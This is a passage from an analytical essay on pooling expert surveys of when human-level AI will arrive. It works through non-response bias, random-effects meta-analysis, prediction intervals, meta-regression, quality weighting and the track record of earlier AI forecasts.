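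Most of this evidence concerns the answers about risk, and someone could be unbiased about risk but biased about dates. The best evidence about dates is that researchers who studied in Asia were underrepresented. Their response rate was 16% below average, and their HLMI forecasts were 11 years earlier than the others'. Correcting for this would move the average answer earlier by at most 0.16 × 11 = 1.8 years, and by 0.9 years if half of the people contacted belonged to this group. If the survey had attracted too many optimists, the correction would be expected to move the average later instead. Women also responded at a lower rate, but they were only about a tenth of the population.

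On this evidence, non-response has probably shifted ESPAI's date by a few years, not decades. The organisers seem to have done more to measure the problem than those of the other surveys in the table. That is a good reason to keep ESPAI in the pool, but it doesn't justify giving it 61% of the weight, because non-response is only one source of bias.

A 100% response rate wouldn't have corrected the mistakes researchers share. In 2022, ESPAI respondents expected AI to be able to write simple Python code by around 2027. In 2023, with almost four times as many respondents, the date moved to 2025. 80,000 Hours thinks AI may have been able to do this in 2023 and definitely could by 2024. The forecast improved because the researchers had seen ChatGPT, and the larger sample had little to do with it.

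Small groups can also be more accurate than large ones. Todd found that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic about the 18 months to October 2026, while AI experts were too pessimistic. Weighting by headcount would give the 18 individuals in AIMultiple's pool, who include several of those leaders, 0.2% of the influence.

### Finding a dominant source and limiting its weight

A leave-one-out check recomputes the pooled date without each source in turn. For the six surveys it gives:

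| Survey removed | Headcount weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2052 | 2058 |
| ESPAI 2016 | 2051 | 2057 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 2050 | 2057 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2060 | 2060 |
| Gruetzemacher 2018 | 2051 | 2056 |
| Zhang 2019 | 2051 | 2057 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 2052 | 2059 |
| All three ESPAI waves | 2059 | 2059 |

With headcount weights, removing ESPAI 2023 changes the result by eight years and removing any other single survey changes it by less than two. With equal weights, no removal changes it by more than about two years. There is a short formula for the change. If P is the pooled date, y is the removed source's date and w is its weight, then

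change = w/(1 − w) × (P − y)

Removing ESPAI 2023 shifts the pooled date by 0.613/0.387 × (2051.95 − 2047) = 7.8 years. A source can be influential because its weight is large, its date is far from the others, or both. LEAP has a small weight and a date close to the pooled one, so removing it changes almost nothing.

The check identifies influential sources, but not wrong ones. When ESPAI 2023 is removed, four of the remaining five surveys date from 2022 or earlier, before most of their respondents could have used ChatGPT. The resulting estimate of 2060 is mostly a summary of older opinion, and later evidence suggests that older opinion put the arrival of advanced AI too late. Headcount weighting may have brought the pool closer to current thinking here, but only because the largest survey happened to be fairly recent. If the 2016 wave had been the largest, the same rule would have pulled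 the pool towards 2061.

Keeping only the latest ESPAI wave, as one would keep only a person's latest statement, makes the imbalance worse. ESPAI 2023 then has 81% of the respondents, and weighting by headcount gives a pooled date of 2049. Weighting the remaining four surveys equally gives 2056.

A weight cap sets a maximum share for any source and divides the excess among the others. With a cap of 25%, ESPAI 2023 and ESPAI 2022 both hit the limit, and the other four surveys share the remaining half in proportion to their headcounts. The pooled date is then 2057. But the three ESPAI waves still have 67% of the weight, so the series as a whole should be capped too. Limiting it to a third of the weight gives a pooled date of 2056.

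The choice of cap is a judgment call, and 20% is about as defensible as 30%, so the analyst should choose one before seeing the results. Equal weights are in effect the tightest possible cap, but they can give small surveys too much influence. If the analyst added a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI, it would count as much as ESPAI, which surveyed 2,778. The random-effects model is a less arbitrary compromise because it estimates from the data how far to move the weights from headcounts towards equality.

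Under any weighting rule, the analyst should report each source's share of the weight beside the result. For the headcount-weighted pool, that would mean reporting a 50% year of 2052, or 2060 without the largest survey, and stating that one survey from October 2023 has 61% of the weight and one survey series has 85%. Readers can then see that one group largely determined the date, even though the pool includes 4,534 people.

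## What does a random-effects model change?

Weighting surveys by headcount makes sense if sampling error is the only reason their results differ. A random-effects model uses the results to estimate how much the surveys differ beyond sampling error, and the larger that estimate, the more equal it makes their weights. For the six surveys with 50% years between 2047 and 2068, it cuts the weight of ESPAI 2023 from 61% to 17% and moves the pooled year from 2051 to 2057.

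### Two models

Let yᵢ be the result of survey i and vᵢ its sampling variance, which is the square of its standard error. The common-effect model assumes that every survey measures the same true value μ and misses it only because of sampling error eᵢ:

yᵢ = μ + eᵢ

If the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the weighted average has variance Σwᵢ²vᵢ, where vᵢ is the variance of survey i's estimate. This is smallest when each weight is proportional to 1/vᵢ. For two surveys with variances of 1 and 4, equal weights give a variance of 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25, which is worse than using the first survey alone. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8. When the answers in every survey have the same spread, weighting by 1/vᵢ is the same as weighting by the number of respondents.

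The random-effects model adds a term:

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Each survey now has its own true value, μ + uᵢ, which is the result it would give if everyone in its population answered. The uᵢ scatter around zero with variance τ², the between-source variance. A survey's result then has variance vᵢ + τ² around μ, so the best weight is 1/(vᵢ + τ²). If τ² is zero, the two models are identical. If τ² is much larger than every vᵢ, all the weights are close to 1/τ² and the sources count almost equally. Recruiting more people then adds little to a survey's weight, because it reduces eᵢ but not uᵢ.

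The standard random-effects model comes from *Meta-Analysis in Clinical Trials* (DerSimonian and Laird, 1986), which re-examined eight published medical reviews. Most of the reviews had pooled trial results without first checking whether the trials agreed. In five of the nine sets of trials, the results differed by more than chance would explain.

### The six surveys, step by step

The calculation is easier on a logarithmic scale because the number of years until arrival can't be negative but can be very large. Let yᵢ be the natural logarithm of the number of years from 2026 to the survey's 50% year. For ESPAI 2023, that is ln(2047 − 2026) = ln 21 = 3.045.

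The sampling variances depend on how widely individual answers vary, which most of the surveys don't report in a comparable form. This section assumes that the logarithms of the answers have a standard deviation of 1. If the typical answer is 30 years, about two thirds of answers then fall between 11 and 82 years. Under this assumption, vᵢ is 1 divided by the number of respondents.

| Survey | People | Years after 2026 | yᵢ | Contribution to Q | Common-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
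|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | 35 | 3.555 | 38.3 | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | 34 | 3.526 | 66.9 | 16.3% | 17.0% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 21 | 3.045 | 90.8 | 61.3% | 17.1% |
| Gruetzemacher 2018 | 165 | 42 | 3.738 | 43.3 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Zhang 2019 | 296 | 34 | 3.526 | 26.8 | 6.5% | 16.6% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 205 | 24 | 3.178 | 0.5 | 4.5% | 16.4% |

**1. Common-effect average.** Weighting each yᵢ by headcount gives 14,623.6/4,534 = 3.225. Since e^3.225 is 25.2, the pooled year is 2051. The headcount average of the calendar years was 2052, because logarithms reduce the influence of late dates. The standard error is 1/√4,534 = 0.015, so the 95% confidence interval is 2050.4 to 2051.9, which contains none of the six results.

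**2. Disagreement.** The statistic Q adds up each survey's squared distance from that average, divided by its sampling variance:

Q = Σ(yᵢ − 3.225)²/vᵢ = 266.6

If sampling error were the only source of differences, Q would average k − 1 = 5, where k is the number of surveys.

**3. Between-source variance.** If the surveys' true values also vary, the expected Q is (k − 1) + τ² × C, where C = Σ(1/vᵢ) − Σ(1/vᵢ)²/Σ(1/vᵢ). Here C is 4,534 − 1,884.1 = 2,649.9. DerSimonian and Laird set the expected Q equal to the observed one and solved for τ²:

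τ² = (266.6 − 5)/2,649.9 = 0.099

If the result is negative, the formula sets τ² to zero. The standard deviation τ is 0.314, so a survey one standard deviation above the average puts the event e^0.314 = 1.37 times as many years away as the average does.

**4. New weights.** ESPAI 2023 gets a weight of 1/(0.0004 + 0.0987) = 10.09, and Gruetzemacher's survey gets 1/(0.0061 + 0.0987) = 9.54. The six weights add up to 58.92, so these two surveys have shares of 17.1% and 16.2%.

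**5. Random-effects average.** The new weighted average is 201.84/58.92 = 3.426, the natural log of 30.7 years, which puts the arrival date at 2057 when counted from 2026. Its standard error is 1/√58.92 = 0.130. The 95% confidence interval is 3.426 ± 1.96 × 0.130, or 2050 to 2066.

The assumed spread of 1 hardly affects the result. Doubling it to 2 makes every sampling variance four times as large, but τ² is still 0.093, ESPAI 2023 gets 18.5% of the weight, and the pooled year is still 2057.

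No survey can have a weight above 1/τ² = 10.1, however many people answer. A survey reaches half of that maximum when vᵢ equals τ², which here takes about ten respondents. So under this model, the AI surveys' large samples add little weight beyond the first few dozen respondents.

### What I² measures

I² is the share of the variation in the results that comes from real differences between the surveys rather than sampling error. It equals (Q − (k − 1))/Q, which is 261.6/266.6 = 98% for the six surveys. An I² above 75% can count as considerable, according to *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers of medical evidence.

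But I² is only a proportion. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (2025) points out that it doesn't show how widely the results vary. Large surveys have so little sampling error that even small disagreements between them make up most of the variation. If the true values of these six surveys had differed by only about 5%, or a year and a half in a forecast of 31 years, I² would still have been about 57%, which Deeks and colleagues' rough guide puts in the range that may be substantial. For AI surveys with hundreds of respondents, τ is more useful because it can be converted into years.

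A high I² is a reason to distrust the common-effect interval, but reviewers often ignore it. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* examined 31 Cochrane reviews that hadn't used a random-effects model and found potentially moderate or large disagreement between the studies in 26 of them. Deeks and colleagues advise against using a significance test to choose the model. The choice should depend on whether the studies could plausibly share one true value, which is implausible for surveys with different questions, populations and dates.

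### Estimating τ² from six results

Six surveys give a poor estimate of how much surveys in general disagree. Statisticians have proposed several replacements for DerSimonian and Laird's formula. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) estimates τ² as the value that makes the observed scatter most probable, after allowing for the average coming from the same data. Deeks and colleagues report that a large simulation study favoured REML, though no method was best in every setting. REML is now the default in Cochrane's software, which offered only the older formula until 2024.

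For the six surveys, REML gives τ² ≈ 0.065, about a third less than the 0.099 from DerSimonian and Laird's formula. Subtracting the average sampling variance of 0.003 from the ordinary variance of the six yᵢ, 0.068, also gives 0.065. DerSimonian and Laird's formula gives more because it measures each distance from the common-effect average, which ESPAI 2023 has pulled to 2051, far from most of the other surveys. The usual warning is the opposite, and *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* (2026) says that the formula tends to underestimate τ² when there are fewer than about ten studies. The pooled year is 2057 with either estimate because the weights are nearly equal in both cases.

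The uncertainty about τ² is much larger than the difference between the two methods' estimates. A 95% confidence interval, which contains the values of τ² compatible with the observed scatter, runs from 0.024 to 0.41. At the lower end, 95% of comparable surveys would have true 50% years between about 2049 and 2068. At the upper end, the range would be 2035 to 2133.

The confidence interval of 2050 to 2066 ignores this uncertainty, because it treats τ² as known. Hartung and Knapp, and separately Sidik and Jonkman, proposed a correction that estimates the variance of the pooled average from the scatter of the results around it:

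variance = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − μ̂)²/((k − 1) × Σwᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the random-effects weight and μ̂ is the pooled average. The interval uses the t-distribution, which has wider tails than the normal distribution when there are few studies. For the six surveys, the variance is 3.353/(5 × 58.92) = 0.0114, so the standard error is 0.107. The multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 to 2.57, and the interval becomes 2049 to 2066.

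The correction barely changes the interval here because the multiplier is larger but the standard error is smaller than the earlier 0.130. It is odd for a correction for uncertainty to reduce the standard error, and Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, discuss a modified version meant to prevent such counterintuitive results. Keeping the larger standard error and the larger multiplier gives 2048 to 2069, the safest of these intervals.

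IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, tested the standard and corrected intervals on simulated trials of treatments that had no effect on average. A 95% interval should wrongly exclude zero 5% of the time. With five trials, one of them ten times as large as the others, the standard interval did so 12% to 15% of the time and the corrected one 5% to 10%. AI surveys also vary widely in size, with ESPAI 2023 almost 17 times as large as Gruetzemacher's survey, so even the corrected interval may be too narrow. IntHout and colleagues urge extra caution with five or fewer studies of very unequal size, and that caution applies almost as much to six.

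### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

The confidence interval shows how precisely the analyst knows the average of the surveys' true values. It can be narrow even if the surveys disagree widely. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) compared eight real trials that agreed closely with 80 invented ones whose results varied widely. Both sets gave the same average and the same confidence interval.

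A prediction interval adds the scatter back in. It estimates where the true value of a new, comparable study would fall, and the formula that Higgins and colleagues proposed is

μ̂ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the pooled average and t comes from the t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. For the six surveys, t is 2.776 and the square root is √(0.0987 + 0.0170) = 0.340. The interval on the log scale is 3.426 ± 0.944, or 12 to 79 years after 2026. If a seventh group of experts answered a comparable question, the model would expect the group's true 50% year to fall between 2038 and 2105.

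If there were 600 surveys with the same scatter instead of six, the average would be more certain, and its confidence interval would shrink to about a year and a half around 2057. The prediction interval would still run from 2043 to 2083, because the groups would disagree as much as before.

The ends of the interval depend on choices with little theory behind them. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes the use of k − 2 degrees of freedom as an ad hoc adjustment. Deeks and colleagues now use k − 1, which gives 2039 to 2100. Also using the REML estimate of τ² gives 2041 to 2089. Together, the two changes move the upper end by 16 years with the same data.

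A 95% prediction interval can also cover more or less than 95% of the true distribution. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated thousands of meta-analyses to measure this coverage. In a scenario with seven studies and an I² of 71%, the intervals from most methods covered 80% to 90% of the distribution on average, but many covered over 99% and a few covered far too little. The 2038 to 2105 interval is therefore probably too wide, with a small chance of being much too narrow, and we can't tell which from the six results.

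### Whose opinion is the average?

The common-effect average of 2051 reflects the opinion of the average respondent, and most respondents come from ESPAI 2023. The random-effects average of 2057 estimates the opinion of the average group of experts that someone might have surveyed in a comparable way. Neither number is wrong. Deeks and colleagues note that a common-effect result can be read as a summary of the included studies without assuming that they share one true value. Read that way, the 18-month confidence interval around 2051 would apply only to the six surveys and not to a seventh.

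The random-effects average is meant to be the average of a population of groups. DerSimonian and Laird regarded their trials as a sample from a population of possible studies. Higgins and colleagues think this is a misinterpretation, because researchers design each study in light of earlier ones and nobody draws studies at random. They recommend a weaker assumption called exchangeability, which means that an analyst who knows which surveys are in the pool, but not their results, should have no reason to expect one survey's true value to be higher than another's.

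The six surveys fail that test. Anyone told that one survey took place in 2016 and another in 2026, with rapid progress in between, would expect different answers. The surveys' definitions also differ. Deeks and colleagues respond to the complaint that meta-analysis mixes apples and oranges by saying that this is fine if the question is about fruit. Here, 2057 is the year by which expert groups surveyed over the past ten years gave, on average, a 50% chance of something like human-level AI. That average is a legitimate thing to estimate, but few people who want an AI timeline are looking for it.

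Neither interval measures forecasting error. The model includes the groups' opinions and their sampling errors but not the actual arrival date, so it can't estimate how far μ is from that date. Dilmegani's list of failed predictions includes the 1965 claim by Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. If six surveys of Simon's colleagues had all given 1985, τ² would have been zero and both intervals would have been narrow bands around that year.

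Reading "2038 to 2105" as a 95% range for when AI will arrive is therefore a serious mistake, because the respondents' uncertainty is much wider. ESPAI 2023's curve gives a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031 and 80% by 2110, so it puts less than 60% of the probability between 2038 and 2105.

### Do the model's assumptions hold?

The standard model assumes that the uᵢ follow a normal distribution, but the six results look more like two clusters, with two surveys at 2047 and 2050 and four between 2060 and 2068. The pooled year of 2057 falls in the gap between them. Six points are too few to establish the shape of a distribution, but if there really are two clusters, the average describes neither. In Mátrai and colleagues' simulations, skewed and two-humped distributions did little harm to the coverage of prediction intervals, so this problem affects the meaning of the average more than the width of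 the interval.

The model also assumes that the uᵢ average out to zero, so that some groups are too early and others too late relative to μ. Part of each uᵢ is a real difference of opinion, and part is bias from how the organisers chose respondents and worded the questions. Higgins and colleagues separate the two, and show that the pooled average equals the average true opinion plus the average bias. They quote a warning that the assumption of independent errors averaging zero "deserves extreme caution". In ESPAI, for example, two question formats gave 50% years of 2040 and 2057 for the same event, a difference of ln(31/14) = 0.79 on the log scale, or about two and a half times τ. If most surveys use the format that gives earlier dates, the pooled year will be too early however many surveys the analyst adds.

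The errors are also supposed to be independent, which is hard to believe of three waves of one survey.

The near-equal weights create another problem, because they give a small study a lot of influence even if it is a bad one. Under the common-effect model, the 21-person survey from the 2009 conference on AGI that Dilmegani lists would have less than 0.5% of the weight. Under random effects, with its date entered as 2050, it would have 10%, against 15% for ESPAI 2023, and would move the pooled year from 2057 to 2056. The people at that conference had chosen to spend several days on AGI, so they were not typical of AI researchers, but the model doesn't account for this because it uses only the sample size and the result.

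Deeks and colleagues warn that if small studies differ systematically from large ones, a random-effects model moves the average towards the small ones. In medicine this usually makes treatments look better than they are, because small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished. Small surveys with late dates have no obvious reason to go unpublished, but the largest of the six surveys has the earliest date, so the random-effects model moves the average later. Deeks and colleagues suggest presenting both analyses or neither when size and result are related. For AI timelines, showing both seems better, because readers can see from the six-year gap between 2051 and 2057 how much depends on one survey.

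With so few sources, an analyst can also leave the results unpooled. Higgins and colleagues think listing the individual results is often more informative when there are only two to four studies. If a pooled figure is necessary, they suggest using plausible values of τ² from outside the data, ideally as a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution the analyst chooses beforehand. But there is no large collection of earlier meta-analyses of AI timelines to take such a prior from.

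### Explaining the differences with regression

A random-effects model treats the differences between surveys as if they were random, though many of them have known causes. Meta-regression tries to explain them by making each survey's expected result depend on its characteristics:

yᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here xᵢ might be the year of the survey, and τ² becomes the variance that xᵢ leaves unexplained.

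Fitting this line to the six surveys gives β₁ = −0.055, which means the remaining time to the 50% year shrinks by about 5% for each year later a survey is held. The unexplained variance falls by half, from 0.065 to 0.032. For a survey held in 2026, the line gives a 50% year of 2049 instead of 2057. This correction for old forecasts is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for β₁ runs from −0.118 to +0.009, so the data are compatible with no trend. The interval for the 2026 figure runs from 2041 to 2060.

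A different choice of xᵢ fits much better. If it records only whether people answered after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the two later surveys average 2048 and the four earlier ones 2062, and the unexplained variance falls by about 90%. This explanation is plausible and probably partly true, but anyone could find it after looking at the results. There are 15 ways to choose two surveys out of six, so if the forecast dates were in random order, the two newest surveys would have the two earliest dates one time in 15. An analyst who tried several characteristics would have a good chance of finding one that fits this well by luck.

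Differences in how the surveys define advanced AI explain their forecasts poorly. The three ESPAI surveys asked about every task, and their forecasts average 2055. The other three asked about easier targets, such as 90% of tasks, and average 2058. Taken literally, the regression implies that people expect the easier event later. More likely, it mixes the effects of definition and date, because Gruetzemacher's survey and Zhang's are old and ESPAI 2023 is recent.

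The effect of who was surveyed is even harder to isolate. LEAP is the only one of the six whose experts include economists and policy specialists, but it is also the newest, the only one limited to non-physical work, and the only one with a date conditional on arrival before 2100. A regression can't separate the effects of these four characteristics because they occur together in a single survey.

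Deeks and colleagues advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies, and suggest at least ten for each characteristic. By that standard, a regression on survey year, definition and population would need about thirty surveys. With six surveys, that regression would estimate four coefficients from six results, and a regression on any five characteristics would normally fit all six results perfectly.

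Comparisons within a single survey, such as between ESPAI's randomly assigned questions and answer formats, are much better evidence, since the year and the population stay the same. The 2022 and 2023 waves of ESPAI are nearly as good a test of the effect of time. Grace and colleagues asked almost the same questions in both and found that expanding from two publication venues to six had no notable effect on opinion. Between the two waves, the 50% year for HLMI moved from 34 to 21 years after 2026, a change of −0.48 in the logarithm. That is almost nine times the yearly trend from the regression, which suggests that opinion jumped and that a straight line is the wrong shape for the trend. An analyst adjusting for wording or date should estimate the adjustment from comparisons like these, apply it before pooling, and leave the remaining differences in τ².

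## Should better sources count for more?

A random-effects model uses only a survey's size and result, so it gives a careless survey almost as much weight as a careful one. An analyst who wants better sources to count for more can score how carefully the organisers worked, ask knowledgeable people which sources they trust, or measure how accurate each source has been on questions with known answers.

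### Scoring the methods

Medical researchers used to score clinical trials by adding up points from a checklist (for example, whether chance alone decided who got the treatment), then multiply each trial's weight by its score.

Jüni, Witschi and colleagues (1999) tested the practice of scoring studies for quality in *The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-analysis*. They used 25 published scales to sort 17 trials into high and low quality. The trials compared two forms of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery. With six of the scales, the newer drug looked better only in the low-quality trials, and with seven, only in the high-quality ones. With the other 12, quality made little difference. A reviewer could change the medical conclusion by choosing a different scale. One item did seem to matter on its own. Trials found a benefit about 35% larger when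 the people judging the outcome knew which drug each patient had received, but combining this item with a dozen others had hidden its effect.

Greenland and O'Rourke (2001) raised a more basic objection in *On the bias produced by quality scores in meta-analysis*. Giving a biased study less weight dilutes the bias without removing it. Suppose three sound surveys correctly put experts' 50% year at 2050, and three flawed ones put it at 2065. Equal weights give 2057 or 2058. Halving the weight of the flawed surveys gives 2055, which is still five years late. Only a weight of zero gives 2050. Quality scores also don't show the direction of a bias, so a survey whose forecast is probably too early and one whose forecast is probably too late can both get 60 points. Greenland and O'Rourke preferred to estimate how much each kind of flaw shifts the results, but that takes far more surveys than anyone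 has run on AI timelines.

Most medical reviewers have given up quality weights. Cochrane tells its reviewers to judge each kind of bias separately and not to add the judgments into a total score.

Doi and Thalib (2008) defended the idea in *A Quality-Effects Model for Meta-Analysis*. They pointed out that a random-effects model also moves weight from large studies to small ones, for reasons unrelated to their quality, and argued that any shift in weight should be based on quality. In their model, a study with a quality score q between 0 and 1 keeps the fraction q of its usual weight, and the other studies share the rest.

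The six surveys from the earlier sections show what this does. Suppose an analyst gives ESPAI 2023 a score of 0.5 and the other five a score of 1:

| Weights | Share of ESPAI 2023 | Pooled 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 61% | 2052 |
| Headcount multiplied by quality score | 44% | 2054 |
| Quality-effects model | 31% | 2056 |

In the quality-effects model, ESPAI 2023 loses half of its 2,778 units of weight, and each of the other surveys gains 278. This moves the pooled date by four years because of a quality score that the analyst made up.

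A survey could also score low for an unfair reason. An analyst might mark ESPAI down because its two question formats gave dates 17 years apart, but we know about that gap only because the organisers tested both formats. A survey with a single format would keep its full score because it would have no visible gap. Checklists seem more useful for deciding whether to include a survey and for finding flaws that an analyst can correct.

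### Asking people whom they trust

In January 2023, Epoch AI published a review in which eight of its staff weighted ten forecasts of AGI or "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Five forecasts came from explicit models and five from people's overall judgment. The staff estimated how likely it was that each model's assumptions and method were essentially right, and that each person making a judgment-based forecast was well calibrated on this problem. Epoch AI scaled each staff member's weights to add up to 1 and averaged them.

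These are the results for the five judgments:

| Source | Average weight | Lowest and highest staff weight | Probability by 2050 | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, eight forecasters | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 60% | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.40 | 63% | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra, AI timelines researcher | 0.17 | 0.05 to 0.47 | 60% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky, writer on AI risk | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.25 | 44% | 2060 |
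| AI Impacts survey (ESPAI 2022) | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.18 | 40% | 2059 |

Sources with fewer people generally got more weight. Each of the eight Samotsvety forecasters had about 460 times as much influence as each of the 738 researchers in the survey.

Epoch AI pooled the judgments with the geometric mean of odds and got a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2045. It pooled the models linearly and got 2089. The staff disagreed even more about how to weight the models. On average, they gave 0.50 to Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates when developers will be able to afford as much computation as it took nature to produce human intelligence. Individual weights ranged from 0.14 to 0.83. They gave an average of 0.28 to a model based on how long researchers have tried to build AGI without success, with individual weights from 0.08 to 0.50.

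Pooling the published probabilities with each staff member's own weights shows how much the disagreement matters:

| Weights | Judgments: probability by 2050 | Models: probability by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff average | 57% | 29% |
| Lowest result from one person's weights | 54% | 16% |
| Highest result from one person's weights | 59% | 41% |
| Equal weights | 53% | 20% |

(Epoch AI's own figure for the models is 27%, because it worked from fitted curves.)

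The choice of weights hardly matters for the judgments. All five put the probability of advanced AI by 2050 between 40% and 63%, and most of the staff gave little weight to the two lowest. The models' probabilities range from 8% to 47%, and the pooled figure depends mostly on how much a person trusts biological anchors. The weights therefore had the most influence on the models, which were also the forecasts the staff disagreed about most.

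Trust in a forecaster is also hard to separate from agreement with the forecast. Epoch AI noticed that staff who gave more weight to Cotra's model tended to give more weight to Cotra's personal forecast too. That is partly reasonable, since Cotra derived the forecast from the model. But the same pattern would appear if staff preferred dates close to their own, and the pooled forecast would then partly repeat their opinions. An organiser could reduce this risk by asking for weights before showing the dates, though anyone who follows the field will roughly know the Metaculus forecast.

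Epoch AI warned readers not to take the weights too literally. The exercise still has a big advantage over a private judgment because anyone who disagrees can use different weights.

### Weights from questions with known answers

In Roger Cooke's method for measuring expertise, usually called the classical model, an analyst asks each expert "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. For each question, the expert gives the three values they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into those bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

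Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions:

| Band | Expected share | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 5% | 0 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 45% | 5 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 45% | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% value | 5% | 1 | 3 |

Expert B's ranges are much too narrow, and six of the ten answers fall outside them. The model measures the mismatch between the observed shares sᵢ and the expected shares pᵢ as

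I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where an empty band adds zero. This comes to 0.075 for A and 0.75 for B. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. For N questions, the analyst finds it by comparing 2N × I with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The values of 2N × I are 1.5 and 15, and the scores are 0.68 for A and 0.0018 for B.

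Calibration alone would reward experts for giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model adds an information score, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the plausible range that band i covers. If the plausible range on every question is 0 to 100, expert A, who always answers 20, 50 and 80, has an information score of 0.23, and expert B, who always answers 40, 50 and 60, has a score of 1.15.

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. That is 0.68 × 0.23 = 0.155 for A and 0.0018 × 1.15 = 0.002 for B, so A gets about 99% of the weight. B's answers were five times as informative, but calibration varies so much more between experts that it nearly always determines who gets more weight. Analysts usually also give zero weight to anyone below a minimum calibration score. They then combine the experts with a linear pool.

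Performance weights will look good on the seed questions used to set them. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested them on other questions and found no clear advantage over equal weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, repeated the test on 33 newer studies, and performance weights did better than equal weights in 26. That is fairly good evidence that the method works when the seed questions resemble the question of interest. For AI timelines, the only available seed questions are about the next few years.

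### How forecasters have done on AI so far

In 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report on the first ESPAI wave, proposed identifying reliable experts by checking their short-range forecasts, since respondents expected AI to reach many milestones within a decade. The target dates for several sets of short-range forecasts have now passed.

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 participants, who were mostly junior and came largely through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. They expected AI to advance quickly, and half gave at least a 50% chance of HLMI arriving in 2030 or earlier.

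| Question | Level when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 41% |
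| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the SWE-bench one was slightly too high. The group's revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across these seven questions, about 700 of 906 ranges (77%) contained it, which suggests good calibration. But the share was 87% for SWE-bench and 58% for revenue. The 47 people whose revenue ranges missed were all surprised by the same event, so an analyst can't treat them as 47 separate tests.

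Earlier forecasts did worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that have been settled. Four of them concern AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
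|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Yet across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

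This matters for timelines because the same groups forecast when a single AI system would pass four tests much like those in the Metaculus AGI question. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Weighting the groups by their accuracy on all 38 questions would treat them equally and give 2053, while using only the AI questions would favour the experts and give a date closer to 2046.

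The AI questions are more relevant, but there are only four, and they amount to one test. Language models improved faster than people expected, which raised all four results. A group that simply tended to predict fast progress would have done well on every question.

More recent forecasts have been too low as well. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. One such miss shouldn't change the weight given to any source by much.

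### What one early event can show

ESPAI also produced a forecast that looked extremely cautious by the end of 2026. Grace and colleagues asked when 39 tasks would become feasible, putting each to about 250 researchers. One task was to solve a problem from a list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that this would be feasible by 2050, 27 years after the survey.

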